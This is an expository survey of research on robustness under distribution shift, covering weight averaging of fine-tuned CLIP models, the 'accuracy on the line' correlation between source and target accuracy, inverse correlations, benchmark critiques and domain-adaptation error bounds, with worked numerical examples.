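Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". They fine-tuned it on ImageNet and then averaged each of its weights before and after:

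θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the original and fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The targets were five other image collections with ImageNet's classes, including sketches and photographs that an older network had misclassified.

| CLIP model | ImageNet accuracy | Average target accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
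| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of original and whole-network weights (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The first three rows show the same conflict that Kumar and colleagues found. The averaged network is better than all three on both measures. Choosing the best α separately for each measure would add only 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.5 on the targets, so the two measures conflict very little along the path between the two sets of weights.

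When only the last layer differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tends to be more confident on the targets and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the average usually agrees with the more reliable model. For example, if the original scores "lemon" 5 points above "orange" for a sketch, and the fine-tuned model scores "orange" 2 points above "lemon", the average puts "lemon" ahead by 1.5 points. This explanation doesn't carry over directly to whole networks, because their outputs aren't linear in their weights. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts gives a network that does no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned network started from the original, and accuracy stayed high for every mix of their weights, for reasons that Wortsman and colleagues leave open.

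In ordinary fine-tuning of a smaller CLIP model, raising the learning rate from very small to moderate improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced target accuracy by 8. Two settings that differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet differed by as much as 8 on the targets, so source accuracy was a poor guide for choosing between them. Averaging the weights removed most of this sensitivity.

The gain probably doesn't depend entirely on CLIP already being good at the target. On satellite images and wildlife photographs, where the original model was right less than 30% of the time, averaging still improved target performance over ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 and 6.2 points. But the method combines what the network learned from two datasets, the web data and ImageNet, so these results don't show that a learner with only the source data could have improved both accuracies.

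### Tests on newer models

Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, still describe fine-tuning as improving source accuracy while often reducing accuracy under shift. Using a linear version of CLIP with a fixed text encoder, they work out which parts of the pretrained weights several methods keep. In this model, plain fine-tuning replaces the weights only in directions that the new data cover.

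One remedy penalises the squared distance from the pretrained weights. It works like ridge regression but pulls the weights towards their old values instead of zero. If the new data have strength s in some direction and the penalty is λ (not the joint error here), the resulting weight is a weighted average of the new solution and the old weight, and the new solution's share is s/(s + λ). With λ = 1, that share is 80% where s = 4 and 20% where s = 0.25. Another remedy, self-distillation, penalises changes in the network's outputs on the new data. The new solution's share is then 1/(1 + λ), which is 50% in both directions when λ = 1.

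Both remedies keep the network from fitting the source fully. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues therefore compare the network's outputs with those of a "teacher" whose weights are averaged over all of training, with the beginning and end counting more. They report higher accuracy under shift for three versions of CLIP and a better balance between source and target. Their linear theory doesn't fully explain the gain, because in it the method and plain fine-tuning converge to the same weights. Any advantage must then come from stopping earlier or from the nonlinearity of real networks.

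Training for one kind of robustness can also reduce another. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examines a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet to withstand small image changes designed to fool it, and copies that model's layers into an ordinary CLIP model, a few at a time. As more layers were copied, accuracy on a separate set of flower photographs gradually fell, for both altered and unaltered images. Most of the networks tested were mixtures that nobody had trained as a whole, so poorly matched layers may explain part of the decline.

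Evidence from language models is less direct. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late checkpoints of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, during fine-tuning on worked solutions. Late checkpoints more often answer correctly on the first try, while early ones give more varied answers. The averaged model was more likely than the late one to solve a competition problem at least once in several attempts, and it improved more with subsequent reinforcement learning. This resembles Wortsman and colleagues' result, but it concerns the variety of answers rather than how source error compares with target error.

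Weight averaging is also used in practice. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) describes a model for finding clothes in shop catalogues. Its developers tried ten values of α and kept the one whose smallest margin over two baselines, across all their benchmarks, was largest. They argue that choosing a single number leaves little room for overfitting. That is reasonable for new images like those in the benchmarks, but the best α could differ for a catalogue unlike any of them.

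## Measurements across many trained models

Another way to look for a trade-off is to measure the source and target accuracy of many trained models and check whether the two rise together. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) did this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules and random forests to large neural networks. In most of their comparisons, models with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy, and the relation was nearly linear.

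The table gives some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Source | Target | Models | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
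| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 (worst region) | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places (pretrained models) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places (models trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

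### Along the line and above it

The relation is this close to linear only when accuracies are plotted on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability equal to that accuracy. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1, and that of 97.7% is about 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, so going from 50% to 60% raises the probit by 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.10.

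Suppose the target probit is 0.7 times the source probit for some shift. A model with 90% source accuracy should have 81.5% target accuracy, and a model with 95% should have 87.5%. Improving a model from 90% to 95% on the source and from 81.5% to 87.5% on the target moves it along the line. A model with 90% on the source and 87.5% on the target would be above the line, because it loses less accuracy under the shift than other models that fit the source equally well.

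Most of the changes Miller and colleagues made only moved models along the line. On CIFAR-10 they changed the models' size, regularisation and optimiser, tested networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and trained on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of the data. R² stayed at 0.99 in each case. Early stopping, which brought a forecast closer to the target in one of the coin examples, did not make these networks more robust.

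Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images but followed a different line for the wildlife cameras. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning also followed their own line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new photographs. They were still less accurate on the new photographs, so Miller and colleagues attribute the usual drop in accuracy partly to training on the source data and partly to the new photographs being harder. All of these models date from 2021 or earlier.

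Domain-adaptation bounds don't predict such lines. They limit the gap between source and target error, so they can determine target accuracy precisely only if it is nearly equal to source accuracy. In these measurements, target accuracy was predictable from source accuracy even though the two clearly differed.

### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common, and the inputs of class y are normally distributed around yμ, with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. The probit of its source accuracy is

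θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

At the target, μ changes to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ changes to γσ. Substituting these gives

target probit = (α/γ) × source probit + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so the last term is close to zero. With β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, its size is at most 0.14 for d = 100 and 0.004 for d = 100,000, with 95% probability. Linear classifiers therefore lie close to the same line, with slope α/γ, whatever their weights.

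The argument holds only if θ and Δ are independent, meaning the shift is unrelated to what the learner picked up from the source. A hospital marker breaks this condition because the learner gives it weight for predicting the source labels, and the shift then changes the relation between marker and labels.

The argument also assumes that the shift doesn't change the shape of the noise. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the photographs.

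The line also did not fit the results on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to detect tumour tissue, and the target images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Networks with a source accuracy of 95% had target accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

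### How a line can hide a trade-off

Even a perfect line across models doesn't rule out a trade-off for each learner. Suppose there are only two inputs, a lung shadow and a marker. In the source, the shadow has mean 1.5y and the marker has mean y, both with independent noise of standard deviation 1. At the target, the marker's mean is −y. If a classifier gives the shadow a weight of 1 and the marker a weight of b, its probits are

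source: (1.5 + b)/√(1 + b²)

target: (1.5 − b)/√(1 + b²)

| Marker weight b | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 1/3 | 95.9% | 86.6% |
| 2/3 (best for the source) | 96.4% | 75.6% |

The trade-off is steepest near the best source fit, where the last half point of source accuracy costs 11 points on the target.

Now compare three learners that all choose b = 2/3 but differ in image quality, which multiplies the means of both inputs.

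| Image quality | Source accuracy, b = 2/3 | Target accuracy, b = 2/3 | Accuracy in both domains, b = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 63.6% | 77.3% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 75.6% | 93.3% |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 85.1% | 98.8% |

The source and target accuracies for b = 2/3 lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.38 on the probit scale. But by ignoring the marker, each learner could gain between 14 and 18 points on the target and would lose only one to four points on the source. The line reflects differences in image quality, which affect both accuracies in the same way. It can't show the trade-off because all three learners rely on the marker to the same degree.

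Even with a high R², some of the best models can also swap ranks between the source and target data. If the target probits of a set of models have a standard deviation of 1, an R² of 0.997 means they typically deviate from the line by about 0.055. At 90% accuracy, that is about one percentage point, which can be as large as the differences between leading models.

### Inverse relations in real data

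Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for trade-offs among versions of the same network. They took ten networks that the creators of Camelyon17 had trained from different random starts and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten epochs with ten random seeds. For nearly every network, target accuracy tended to fall as source accuracy rose, though source accuracy varied only slightly.

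They also trained 24 last layers at a time to cover a wider range, with a penalty that pushed the layers to respond to different features. These classifiers showed a clear inverse relation, but also a rising trend. This suggests that target accuracy improves with source accuracy up to a point, then declines as the classifier fits the source more closely.

The pattern disappears if one plots all ten networks together, using only ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs. The points then form a nearly vertical line, with similar source accuracies and very different target accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues saw the same shape in a large 2022 study and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

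Choosing models by source accuracy hides a trade-off in the same way. In the marker example, someone who kept only the classifier with the best source accuracy would not see that b = 0 does better on the target. Teney and colleagues criticise two studies for this. One discarded every model whose source accuracy was below the maximum. The other tuned its methods for source accuracy, so that all of them scored 98–99% on the source data, and reported no correlation between source and target accuracy.

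Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets, this time with standard training methods, and found inverse relations of varying strength in four. The inverse relation was clear when networks sorted research abstracts from a later period into subject areas and when they classified birds on misleading backgrounds. With online comments, the trade-off was pronounced when the whole network was fine-tuned and minimal when only the last layer was. With yearbook portraits from different periods, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a slight trade-off among the best models. The fifth dataset, used to predict hospital readmission, showed a mostly positive relation.

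In each training run on the abstracts and birds, Teney and colleagues compared the epoch with the highest source accuracy to the epoch with the highest target accuracy. Some gap between the two would appear by chance, because they picked the second epoch by its target accuracy. Chance is less likely to explain the same downward trend in nearly all of the Camelyon17 networks.

These trade-offs are limits of particular learners. Teney and colleagues report that methods that use extra knowledge of the task have beaten both the highest source accuracy and the highest target accuracy they measured on Camelyon17. They doubt that more data alone would help, since a larger sample from the same source contains the same misleading associations.

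### The dispute over benchmarks

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks don't include the kind of shift that would expose harmful reliance on spurious features. A model can depend heavily on such a feature and still do well if the feature predicts the label in the target data too. Harmful reliance may therefore be common even if models that fit the source better usually do better on the target.

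Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that the strong positive correlation between source and target accuracy should then disappear. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined show that correlation. On such benchmarks, ordinary training often achieves the highest target accuracy, so a method that removes spurious features can look useless even if it would help under a harsher shift. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that future tests use data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the spurious associations.

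A positive line alone doesn't prove that a benchmark is unsuitable. In the marker example, using the marker greatly increases error under the shift, yet the line is perfect because all the learners use the marker equally. Testing a benchmark requires models that differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature.

A benchmark's average can also hide groups of examples on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched target datasets for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. In some standard benchmarks, these groups make up more than half of the target data.

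For example, suppose a better source fit lowers accuracy from 70% to 66% on 60% of the target cases and raises it from 60% to 85% on the rest. Overall target accuracy still rises, from 66% to 73.6%. A search for reversed examples will find some by chance, so a group's size alone doesn't establish a real failure. The paper reports that the groups are semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

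It would be risky to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment, a tendency Salaudeen criticises in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

### Computing the bounds for real networks

Unlike a correlation measured on past shifts, a bound is meant to give a guarantee for a new one. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) surveys 25 papers that give bounds for learners without target labels. None of them had computed its full bound on data. In 22 of them, the bound contains a term that a developer can't estimate without target labels, often the joint error λ or a variant of it.

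Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds, two from earlier papers and two they adapted themselves. They chose favourable conditions, with a pure covariate shift and a source in which every possible target input could also occur. One task used handwritten digits. In the other, networks had to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. The source for this task was one collection of X-rays plus 20% of a second, and the target was the remaining 80% of the second.

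Under these assumptions, importance weights can replace λ. Each source example gets a weight w, the probability of its input at the target divided by its probability at the source. The average weighted source error then equals the target error. The remaining difficulty is that the developer has only a sample.

To handle the sampling error, Breitholtz and Johansson used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution centred on the trained weights. The bound compares this distribution with another one, the prior, which must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. With m such examples, it is

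target error ≤ (weighted source error)/g + w_max [KL + ln(1/δ)] / [2g(1 − g)m]

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, w_max is the largest weight, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses in advance. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In both tasks w_max was about 11. With m = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and g = 0.5, a KL of 10,000 makes the second term 2.2, so the bound is useless. With a KL of 100 the term is 0.023, and the bound limits the target error to at most 12.3% when the weighted source error is 5%.

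The bounds therefore depend heavily on the prior. When the prior did not depend on the data, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks. Breitholtz and Johansson then trained a network for one epoch on part of the source data, centred the prior on the result, and finished training on all of the data. They computed the bounds on the part that had not been used to form the prior. This brought some of the bounds well below 1.

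The tightest bound had a term that depended on target labels, which Breitholtz and Johansson supplied for the test. The importance-weighting bound was nearly as tight without them, but it used exact weights, which the researchers knew because they had mixed the datasets themselves. In practice, a developer would have to estimate the weights, and a small error in them could change the bound considerably. The method doesn't apply if the source contains no images like those in the target.

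The bounds were also poor guides to training. The epoch with the lowest bound generally did not have the lowest target error, because the KL term kept growing as the weights moved away from the prior. It remained unclear whether the bounds can help choose between network architectures.

### Replacing λ with an assumption about the labels

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, don't require the source to cover the target. They start from an identity. If y\* is the rule that gives the correct labels, the target error of a classifier h is

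er_T(h) = er_S(h) + [dis_T(h, y\*) − dis_S(h, y\*)]

where dis_T and dis_S are again the rates of disagreement on target and source inputs. The bracket is the disagreement discrepancy between h and y\*. No one knows y\* on the target, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. They assume that the critic's disagreement discrepancy is at least as large as that of y\*.

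Suppose h is wrong on 10% of source inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 33% of target inputs. The bound on the target error is 10% + 33% − 3% = 40%, plus a margin for sampling error. With 10,000 examples from each domain and 99% confidence, the margin is 3.4 percentage points.

The largest disagreement discrepancy over a class of critics is the predictor-specific discrepancy of Zhang, Liu and colleagues. Their bound adds λ to it, and Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption removes the need for λ. If the class contains y\*, λ is zero and the best critic in the class satisfies the assumption. If the class doesn't contain y\*, the assumption can still hold, but unlabelled data can't confirm it. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound.

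Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is plausible because real-world labels are not chosen to make a particular classifier fail. They tested it on 11 image datasets, using linear critics that received either all of the network's final features or only its score for each class. The table compares these with an existing method that estimates accuracy from the network's confidence. The bound holds when the true error is no larger than the predicted error, and the gap is the average absolute difference between the two, in percentage points. The last two columns are for networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable.

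| Method | Holds, other networks | Gap, other networks | Holds, matched features | Gap, matched features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic uses all features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic uses class scores | 98.9% | 14.9 | 75.0% | 9.5 |
| Critic uses class scores, no sampling margin | 75.6% | 8.9 | 43.3% | 6.4 |
| Confidence-based estimate | 28.9% | 6.7 | 13.3% | 8.5 |

For the networks without matched features, the critic on class scores was almost always safe but off by about 15 points on average. The confidence-based method was closer on average but usually predicted too low an error. Giving the critic more features made the bound safer and looser, just as a richer hypothesis class raises the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

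The failures with matched features occur because the training discourages differences between the domains, leaving a critic few to use even if the labels have changed. In the folded interval example, every critic's disagreement discrepancy is zero, so the classifier that fits the source perfectly and fails on the whole target would get a bound equal to the sampling margin.

Rosenfeld and Garg also used target labels to check their assumption afterwards. They could show with high probability that it held on more than half of the datasets, and the test did not indicate that it failed on any of them. A developer without target labels can't run this check and has to judge whether the new shift resembles those in the benchmarks.

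### A bound for covariate and concept shift

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) also avoids λ and allows the relation between inputs and labels to change. Zhao and colleagues' replacement for λ, the difference between the two labelling rules, is undefined for target inputs that can't occur in the source. Chen and Xia instead pair source inputs with target inputs, keeping the average distance within pairs small, and compare the labels within each pair.

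Let (x, y) be a source case and (x′, y′) the target case paired with it. If the loss is the absolute error, the triangle inequality gives

|y′ − h(x′)| ≤ |y − h(x)| + |h(x) − h(x′)| + |y − y′|

If h changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, the middle term is at most L times that distance. Averaging over all pairs gives

target error ≤ source error + L × (average distance between inputs) + (average difference between labels)

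For example, with a source error of 0.05, L = 0.5, an average distance of 0.2 and an average label difference of 0.1, the target error is at most 0.25. The bound depends, through L, on how sensitive the learner is to input changes. L covers changes in every direction, so a predictor that is sensitive only to harmless changes gets the same penalty as one that relies on a hospital marker.

Chen and Xia tested the bound by predicting how mutations affect the heat stability of enzymes. They trained a small network with 20 input features on the largest of 180 enzyme families and applied it to the other 179. They report that the errors were generally just below the bound. This is encouraging for small models, but a large image network has many more inputs, and its L may be much larger or hard to calculate.

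Noisy labels can also make the estimate of the label difference too high. Suppose 30% of patients at both hospitals have pneumonia and the inputs contain no information about which ones. Nothing has shifted, but two paired patients will have different diagnoses 42% of the time, so the estimated label difference will be 0.42. Chen and Xia prove that the noise in the two domains limits this excess, and they expect the excess to be small in most applications.

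Only a developer who has target labels can estimate the bound, because the method compares actual source labels with actual target labels. That developer can also measure the target error directly. With 1,000 labelled target cases that the learner has not trained on, and a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss on those cases is within 0.043 of the true target error with 95% probability. The bound is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for estimating target error, since it separates the possible effect of changed inputs from that of changed labels.
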